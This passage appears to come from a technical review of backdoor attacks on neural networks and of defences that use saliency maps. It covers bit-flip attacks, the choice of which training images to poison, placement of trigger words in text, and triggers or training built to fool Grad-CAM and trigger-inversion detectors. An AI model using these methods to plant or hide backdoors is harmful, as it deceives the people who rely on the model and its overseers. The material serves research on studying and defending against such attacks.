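Chen and colleagues attribute TBT's poor result on SVHN to its choice of layer. TBT always changes the last layer, while on VGG-16 their search picked the bias terms of a convolutional layer. Their own attack was less successful when they made it use the last layer. They didn't run ProFlip with TBT's neurons, with random neurons, or without the neuron term in the loss, so it remains unknown how much the saliency score contributes.

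Their experiments also keep the trigger in one corner, as do most TBT experiments. When Rakin and colleagues moved it to the top left for the four target classes with the lowest success rates, those rates rose by 6 to 16 points. Because they picked classes that had done badly in the original corner, some improvement was to be expected.

### The Aegis defence

ProFlip and TBT both rely on the network's answer coming from its last layer. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small extra classifiers to the hidden layers so that the answer can come from earlier in the network. For each image, the defended network picks a few of these classifiers at random and uses the answer from the first one whose confidence is high enough. Changes near the end of the network then often have no effect, because an earlier classifier has already labelled the image.

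The extra classifiers still depend on the layers before them. To prepare them for changes in those layers, the defender trains them on both normal activations and activations from a copy of the network with its most influential bits flipped. The original network stays unchanged, and clean accuracy falls by less than two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tested two network designs on four datasets and allowed 50 bit flips. These are the lowest and highest success rates over the eight combinations:

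| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, with an attacker who knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64.1% to 100% | 10.1% to 36.0% | 27.0% to 58.1% |
| ProFlip | 77.4% to 99.1% | 15.6% to 33.9% | 25.8% to 43.6% |

The informed ProFlip attacker sums the outputs of all the classifiers and computes the saliency map on the total. This works better than ignoring the defence but still fails more often than it succeeds. One reason is that the weight search tends to concentrate its changes in one layer, which leaves the classifiers before that layer unaffected. Wang and colleagues describe the neuron stage as choosing the largest gradients, without mentioning JSMA's product or sign conditions, so the defence might look weaker against a more faithful version of the original attack.

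With up to 500 flips on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, attackers who ignored the Aegis defence succeeded 58.3% of the time with ProFlip and less than 13% of the time with TBT. An attack on that scale is unrealistic for now. When Wang and colleagues carried out a Row Hammer attack on a real computer, a single flip took tens or even hundreds of seconds, so 50 would take hours. Their ten-flip TBT attack succeeded 77.8% of the time on an undefended network and 2.0% of the time with Aegis. Whether an attack is practical therefore depends largely on whether it needs 12 flips or 413.

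Chen and colleagues also suggest defending against the attack by storing the most vulnerable weights as several smaller tables, which the computer multiplies together when it needs the weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this reduced ProFlip's success rate from 97.9% to 73.7%, even though the attacker flipped 111 bits instead of 12.

### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker who can only supply training data cannot alter the finished network but can choose which images to poison. Most attackers pick them at random. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPSS*, instead select a diverse set of images with salient features, and report results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They state that the number of poisoned images needed for a given success rate "can be minimized by 38.44% of that under random selection". If random selection needs 500 images, this could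 mean about 308 or 192, depending on whether the number falls *by* 38.44% or *to* 38.44%.

*Random, Latent and Salient Backdoor Attacks on Deep-Learning Models*, an undated student paper by several of the same researchers (Lyu, Lin and colleagues), measures an image's salience by how confidently clean classifiers recognise it, not by a gradient. The researchers split the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, trained a classifier on each of four parts, and used all four classifiers to score the images in the fifth. An image qualified only if every classifier labelled it correctly, and its score was the average softmax probability. The researchers then added a BadNets trigger to the top-scoring 1% and changed their labels.

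At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with these images, 90.4% with random ones and 88.4% with images that the classifiers got wrong or were least sure about. This order fits the paper's explanation that an image with strong features of its true class forces the network to rely on the trigger to learn the wrong label. But a gain of 2.9 points on one dataset and one network is small, and the student paper doesn't report repeated runs. Success also fluctuated during training, especially for the other two selections. Unlike the later strategy, the student paper's method has no step for making the selection diverse.

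Choosing training images by gradient size doesn't seem to work especially well. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes earlier research on clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. That research compared three ways to find difficult images: high loss, a large gradient, and frequent "forgetting events", where the network learns to classify an image correctly but later misclassifies it. Selecting images by forgetting events worked best.

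This finding favours hard images and the student paper favours easy ones, but the two findings may be compatible. In a clean-label attack, the object matches the label, so a network can ignore the trigger if the object is easy to recognise. When the attacker changes the label, a recognisable object contradicts it, and the trigger becomes the best available predictor of the label.

Scoring images one at a time may select near-duplicates that teach the network the same thing. To avoid this, the more recent *Diversity Matters* (2026) proposes grouping the images by their features in an already trained network, with one group for each image to be poisoned, and taking the image closest to the centre of each group. This needs neither a saliency score nor a surrogate trained for the task. The method had the highest average success rate of seven selection methods in all six combinations of dataset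 and attack, at 96.30% overall, and beat the runner-up by 4.60 points on average.

*Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attack* addresses another weakness of choosing images by score. If the trigger is very faint and most of the selected images come from a few classes, the backdoor works well on some classes and badly on others. The method finds the images that contribute most to the backdoor using influence functions, which estimate how a training image affects a model's behaviour. It also balances the selection across classes.

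### Malware and text

Small changes make less sense for other kinds of data. A program either imports a certain library or doesn't, and a word can't be changed by 1%. Many malware classifiers also use decision trees, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

Severi and colleagues (2021) used SHAP values to guide poisoning attacks on malware classifiers. SHAP divides a model's output among the input features by estimating how much each feature contributes when combined with different sets of the others. It can be computed without derivatives. It measures the effect of a feature's presence, while the Jacobian score measures the effect of a slight change in the feature's value.

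Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Trigger Where It Hurts*, choose where to place trigger words in a text. Their method, Sensitron, hides each word and measures how much the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) changes. It also measures how far the text's meaning shifts by comparing numerical representations of the sentence with and without the word. A model trained on these scores then predicts the sensitive words in new texts.

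The attacker refines the ranking with approximate SHAP values. For the most sensitive words, these values come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the derivatives of the model's output along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Sensitron therefore uses some gradients, but unlike the Jacobian score, it doesn't combine a target class's derivatives with those of competing classes. Finally, a language model generates trigger phrases that fit the context, and the attacker ranks them.

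Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 97.8%, 5.8 points above the best earlier method, and 85.4% with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Because Sensitron also chooses the wording of the trigger, the improvement can't be credited to the positions alone. They also report a correlation of 0.83 between their importance scores and the attack's success. This is more relevant here because it suggests that sensitivity can predict where a backdoor in text will work, although the result doesn't cover the Jacobian score or images.

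### What each method differentiates

Among these methods for planting a backdoor, only ProFlip's neuron stage uses the adversarial saliency score. JSMA is in the first row for comparison.

| Method | What the attacker differentiates | With respect to | What the attacker selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Every class output | Input pixels | Pixels to change |
| ProFlip, neuron stage | Every class output | Activations entering the last layer | Neurons for the trigger to excite |
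| ProFlip, weight stage | A loss for the target class and the chosen neurons | Stored weights | Weights to change |
| TBT | The classification loss | Last-layer weights to the target class | Neurons to excite and weights to change |
| Student paper on salient images | Nothing, since the score is average confidence | Not applicable | Training images to poison |
| SHAP-guided malware poisoning | Nothing, if SHAP compares outputs directly | Not applicable | Features of a program |
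| Sensitron | The model's output, for the most sensitive words only | The input text | Word positions |

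## Using sensitivity maps to find a planted trigger

A backdoor makes a model unusually sensitive to a few pixels, and a defender may be able to see this in a sensitivity map. A trigger can change the label of almost any image using the same few pixels. If turning nine black pixels white has to close a gap of 6 between the true class's logit and the target's, each pixel must narrow the gap by about 0.67 on average.

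However, a high average doesn't guarantee a high derivative on a clean image. A backdoored model may barely react until the trigger is almost complete, just as the two-input AND network barely reacts until its input is nearly right. A map computed on a clean image would then show little sensitivity at the trigger's position.

A defender who downloads a trained model may have only clean images and want to know whether the model has a backdoor. A defender who already has suspicious images wants to locate the trigger in them.

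### Comparing the heatmaps of different classes

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) proposes a detector for a defender who has only clean images. For each image, the method differentiates every class's logit with respect to the pixels. It avoids softmax outputs because a fall in other logits can by itself raise a class's probability. During the backward pass, it discards negative derivatives, which leaves a heatmap of positive contributions for each class.

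They then calculate three numbers for each class, and expect all three to be low for a backdoor's target:

- The total of all values in the heatmap, which should be small if only the trigger's area lights up.
- The heatmap's roughness, or how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, which should be small if the bright area is a single patch.
- The number of pixels on which heatmaps from different images disagree, which should be small if the same area lights up whatever the image shows.

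A weighted sum of these numbers gives each class one score. To find outliers, Huang and colleagues use

anomaly index = |score − median score| / median absolute deviation,

where the denominator is the median distance of the scores from their own median. They flag a class if its score is below the median and its index exceeds 2. Take five invented classes with scores of 38, 46, 50, 53 and 55. The median is 50, the distances from it are 12, 4, 0, 3 and 5, and the median distance is 4. The first class has an index of 12 / 4 = 3, so the detector flags it.

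The team tested models trained with 1% poisoned data. On MNIST, the index was 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger and between 6.05 and 6.67 for triggers from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 pixels. On GTSRB, they trained 20 backdoored models with different trigger patterns, positions and sizes. The detector flagged only the correct class in all 20. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class, included the correct class in only 13 cases and mostly failed on large triggers. It also took more than ten times as long.

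These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because they include only one clean model per dataset. The clean models' indices were 1.77 on MNIST and 1.34 on GTSRB, both below the cut-off. If a clean model's class scores followed a bell curve, and the index were scaled so that 2 meant two standard deviations, about 2.3% of classes would cross the cut-off by chance. Roughly six in ten clean models with 43 classes would then have at least one flagged class. Real scores may produce fewer false alarms, but only a test on many clean models could show that.

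The third number, the disagreement count, seems to provide most of the useful information. In a test on one GTSRB model, neither the heatmap's total nor its roughness flagged any class. The disagreement count flagged the target and two classes that weren't targets, and only the combination flagged the target alone. The total is a doubtful measure because a very strong response to a small trigger could increase it. The disagreement formula is also flawed. It counts a pixel if an odd number of heatmaps highlight it, which works for two images, but with three images it counts a pixel highlighted in every heatmap as a disagreement.

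### How the heatmap differs from the adversarial saliency map

Both maps start with the derivatives of logits with respect to pixels and depend on the signs of those derivatives. The JSMA score also requires the other classes' combined output to fall, while Huang and colleagues use one class's logit at a time. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore gets a JSMA score of zero but appears in every heatmap. Comparing heatmaps across classes partly makes up for this, because a pixel that is bright in every heatmap doesn't make any one class an outlier.

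Because negative derivatives are discarded at each stage, the heatmap is also no longer a row of the Jacobian. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 3 through one hidden neuron and lowers it by 5 through another. The true derivative is −2, but clipping leaves only the +3. JSMA has a separate map for pixels worth darkening. This heatmap has no equivalent, so a trigger made of dark pixels could be harder to see.

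An attacker using JSMA uses the map to choose the best pixels to change in one image, while a defender uses maps to find an area that stays important across images.

### A map without a particular input

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking Interpretation*, build a picture of what a model associates with a class, without tying it to any one image. They begin with a black picture and apply it as a change to a batch of 128 images. For each altered image, they compute a gradient, which shows how to change the image so that the model is more likely to assign it to the chosen class. They average these gradients and use the result to update the picture. Limiting the overall size of the change encourages shapes instead of a few extreme pixels. After 650 rounds, they clean the picture by suppressing parts that hardly activate the model's convolutional layers, then repeat the process.

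This resembles running JSMA on a black image, but here many images contribute to every step. Because the picture develops over hundreds of steps, it could reveal a trigger that a single derivative on a clean image would miss.

Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored VGG-16 models on ImageNet. Each model's picture of its target class contained visible traces of the trigger. One model labelled any image with a Nike logo as a castle, and its picture of "castle" contained parts of the logo. They argue that maps of individual images can't reveal a backdoor when the defender has no triggered image, but NeuronInspect found backdoors without one on smaller datasets by comparing such maps.

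Their test covers only visible triggers, and a person has to recognise the traces. It gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Each picture took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 on one graphics card, so inspecting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days.

### Subtracting one heatmap from another

A defender with some triggered images can look for the area that matters only when the model is wrong. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the defender has test images that include a few poisoned ones, and knows every image's true label. A decision tree first learns rules about neuron activations that separate correct from incorrect classifications. The method uses these rules, not the heatmaps, to judge whether a new image looks poisoned.

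Usman and colleagues make the heatmaps with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. They average the heatmaps over the misclassified images that fit a rule, and separately over all correctly classified images. They rescale both averages to add up to 1 and subtract the second from the first. If a corner accounts for 0.30 of the misclassified average and 0.05 of the correct one, and the centre accounts for 0.40 and 0.60, the differences are 0.25 for the corner and −0.20 for the centre. The corner probably contains the trigger, even though the centre has a larger share of both averages. When the rules flag a new image, the system blacks out the pixels with the largest differences and classifies the image again.

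The triggers in the main experiment were white squares in the bottom-right corner. In each cell below, the first figure is for a defender who had 25% of the poisoned images set aside for analysis, or 1,250 on MNIST. The second is for a defender with 1%, or 50 on MNIST:

| Dataset | Poisoned images detected | Poisoned images labelled correctly after masking | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
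| MNIST | 86.5%, 54.2% | 85.8%, 31.0% | 0.9%, 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1%, 75.8% | 62.3%, 47.8% | 1.7%, 1.5% |
| GTSRB | 95.4%, 91.8% | 93.5%, 70.6% | 0.5%, 0.3% |

With fewer poisoned examples, correct labelling fell much more than detection. On GTSRB, correct labelling fell by 23 points and detection by less than 4, so finding the trigger's exact area seems to take more examples than recognising its effect on the neurons. The CIFAR-10 model labels only 82% of clean images correctly, so even removing the trigger perfectly from every detected image would give the correct label for only about 68% of the poisoned images.

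Averaging heatmaps helps only if the trigger covers the same area each time. Usman and colleagues also tested DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image, here to look like a sunset. The neuron rules still detected 88.3% of the poisoned images, but masking the highlighted pixels gave the correct label for only 4.6%. Using a second set of neuron rules to guess the true label, without masking, raised this to about 20%.

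### Clustering the heatmaps of training images

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) use heatmaps to clean a training set. They assume the defender already knows which class is suspicious, and try to separate its poisoned images from the rest.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class's output backwards through the layers while keeping the total the same. The values are therefore shares of the output, not derivatives. A clustering program then divides the class's images into two groups by heatmap similarity. The distance between two heatmaps depends on how the important pixels lie relative to one another, not on where they are in the image, so two images with the same sticker in different places can end up in the same group.

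Schulth and colleagues put a 3 by 3 yellow-green sticker on GTSRB photographs of 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs. They compared their method with an older one that clusters neuron activations:

| Poisoned share of the class | Heatmaps: poisoned images caught | Heatmaps: clean images flagged | Activations: poisoned images caught | Activations: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
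| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.06% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

At 5%, the heatmaps are clearly better. At 2%, both methods miss every poisoned image and flag almost half of the clean ones, although the backdoor still succeeds 100% of the time. The program always forms two groups, so when there are too few poisoned images, it probably divides the class by some other difference. It would also split a class with no poisoned images, so both methods rely on the assumption that the defender has found the right class.

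The method also catches fewer poisoned images when the sticker is faint. In a second attack, the poisoned images kept their correct labels and made up a third of the class. With a sticker that changed colour values by 128 out of 255, the heatmaps caught 99.1% of poisoned images. With a change of 64, they caught 74.1% and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean images. Clustering activations caught more poisoned images at that strength (90.4%) but also flagged more clean ones (7.1%). With a change of 32, the heatmaps caught only 58.5%, but the attack succeeded only 25.7% of the time.

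All these experiments used one small network and one dataset. Schulth and colleagues suggest using activations for a first check and heatmaps for closer inspection, because comparing heatmaps takes much longer.

### Triggers in chest X-rays

Medical imaging is an obvious use for such maps, because a doctor can judge whether the highlighted area makes sense. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, trained a backdoored model on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They put a trigger of black pixels on 40% of the training images.

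On an example image without the trigger, Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of the lungs. With the trigger in the middle of the image, the highlighted area moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. Nwadike and colleagues then applied Grad-CAM to a middle layer instead of the last convolutional one. The highlighting followed the trigger more closely in the middle layer, even though the two layers' grids have the same dimensions. They attribute the difference to earlier layers responding more to simple patterns, such as a few dark pixels.

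Attention moved to the trigger in these examples, as it did in the CIFAR-10 maps of Abad and colleagues. But Nwadike and colleagues compared the same X-ray with and without the trigger, and a radiologist would have only one version. The middle-layer map also had some stray highlights on the clean image. Nwadike and colleagues didn't measure how often a doctor would spot a poisoned image or suspect a clean one, and they didn't test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to see disease.

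### Training a model to produce false maps

A defender who trusts a map assumes that the model's developer hasn't tampered with it. The attacks in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* break this assumption while leaving the model's predictions mostly intact. The trigger was a common photo filter for bird photographs and, for chest X-rays, a Moiré effect, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen.

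The table gives the percentage of triggered images whose maps the attack altered enough to count as a success. The first figure is for moving the highlighted area to the image's border, and the second for lowering the scores of the most important pixels:

| Map | Birds, VGG19 | Birds, ResNet50 | X-rays, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 99.5%, 98.1% | 99.8%, 99.7% | 83.7%, 88.0% |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels | 79.1%, 59.6% | 43.5%, 47.1% | 75.0%, 63.1% |
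| VisualBackProp, which uses no gradients | 99.7%, 96.4% | 99.9%, 77.3% | 94.0%, 99.2% |

More than 90% of the maps for clean images remained correct. The pixel gradient, the closest of the three to the Jacobian score, was the hardest to falsify, though the paper used a different success threshold for each kind of map. Attacking it also reduced the bird classifiers' accuracy more. ResNet50 recognised 81.7% of clean images before the attacks, about 77% after the attacks on the pixel gradient, and about 82% after those on Grad-CAM.

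An inverted version of the attack makes the maps false on clean images and correct only when the trigger is present. It altered the maps of 45% to nearly 100% of clean images, depending on the model and method. Someone inspecting such a model with clean images would therefore see misleading maps.

These experiments show that a model can produce plausible maps on clean images and misleading ones on triggered images. They don't show that someone could plant an ordinary backdoor and hide it from every map, because the attackers need control of the training process and don't make the model misclassify anything.

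### Why gradient searches find ordinary backdoors

Neural Cleanse is an example of trigger inversion, in which the defender tries to reconstruct the trigger. Most such searches use gradients, as saliency maps do, but take many steps instead of relying on one map.

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) investigated why these searches work so well. They found that existing attacks tend to create backdoors that also respond to inexact copies of the trigger. The model's output changes slowly around an image that carries the trigger, so a search can succeed by getting close to the pattern. Across ten attacks, backdoors that tolerated larger changes to the trigger were generally easier for Neural Cleanse to detect.

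A backdoor can work without this tolerance. Zhu and colleagues built one that responds to a much narrower range of patterns, and they report that it evades gradient-based inversion while working reliably. Suppose only patterns within 0.01 of the trigger activate the backdoor and the search moves in steps of 0.1. The search can pass over the trigger, and smaller steps make the search slow and more likely to settle on some other pattern.

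They studied trigger inversion, not saliency maps, and a narrower backdoor could make the maps either more or less useful. If the output is flat around a triggered image, a pixel gradient computed there may be small even though the trigger determines the label. A narrower backdoor has a steeper slope around the triggered image, which might make the trigger easier to see in a suspect image. On a clean image, however, the model may react even less to the trigger's pixels, which would make a detector like NeuronInspect less useful.

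### Recent tests against stealthier triggers

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, describes Februus, a defence that uses a heatmap to find a suspected trigger, removes that area and fills the gap before classifying the image. According to the survey, such methods can work very well against visible patches that stay the same, but triggers that are spread out or vary from image to image often bypass them. Attackers can also design triggers to make them less salient.

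Several recent attacks seem to do this successfully. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps of a model backdoored with its Grond attack look the same as those of a clean model. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports the same for triggers that differ from image to image, and its maps still highlight meaningful parts of the picture. *3S-Attack* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to help generate its trigger, then tests the attack against defences that include Grad-CAM.

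In object detection, where a model locates objects as well as naming them, a trigger can be based on spatial relationships between objects instead of a pattern. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses such a trigger and reports that Grad-CAM reveals neither its location nor its form. A heatmap can highlight the objects, but it has no obvious way to show that the relationship between them is the cause.

These results come from the attacks' developers. Visual comparisons of heatmaps also don't give a detection rate. An attack that leaves the heatmap unchanged may still fail against other defences. In the tests of sample-specific triggers, SampDetox, a defence that perturbs the images, reduced the attack's success rate to 17.0%.

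Some newer defences look for a change in the model's response instead of a hot spot in one map. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) gradually masks more of an image and tracks the features that a vision model computes from it. If the image contains a trigger, these features stay almost constant until the mask covers about half of the trigger. They then change abruptly as the model's attention returns to the rest of the image. The paper reports this for patches and for triggers blended into the whole image, and attributes it to the trigger taking nearly all of the model's attention. The sample-specific attack challenges that explanation because its heatmaps remain on the object, but the two papers study different kinds of models and maps.

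In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address attacks that place the trigger over the object, where an ordinary heatmap would be bright anyway. They argue that earlier detectors work mainly when the trigger is small and separate from the object, and they try to separate the trigger's effect from the effect of the object's own features. They report detecting every attack they tested, even when they combined attacks and the trigger overlapped the object.
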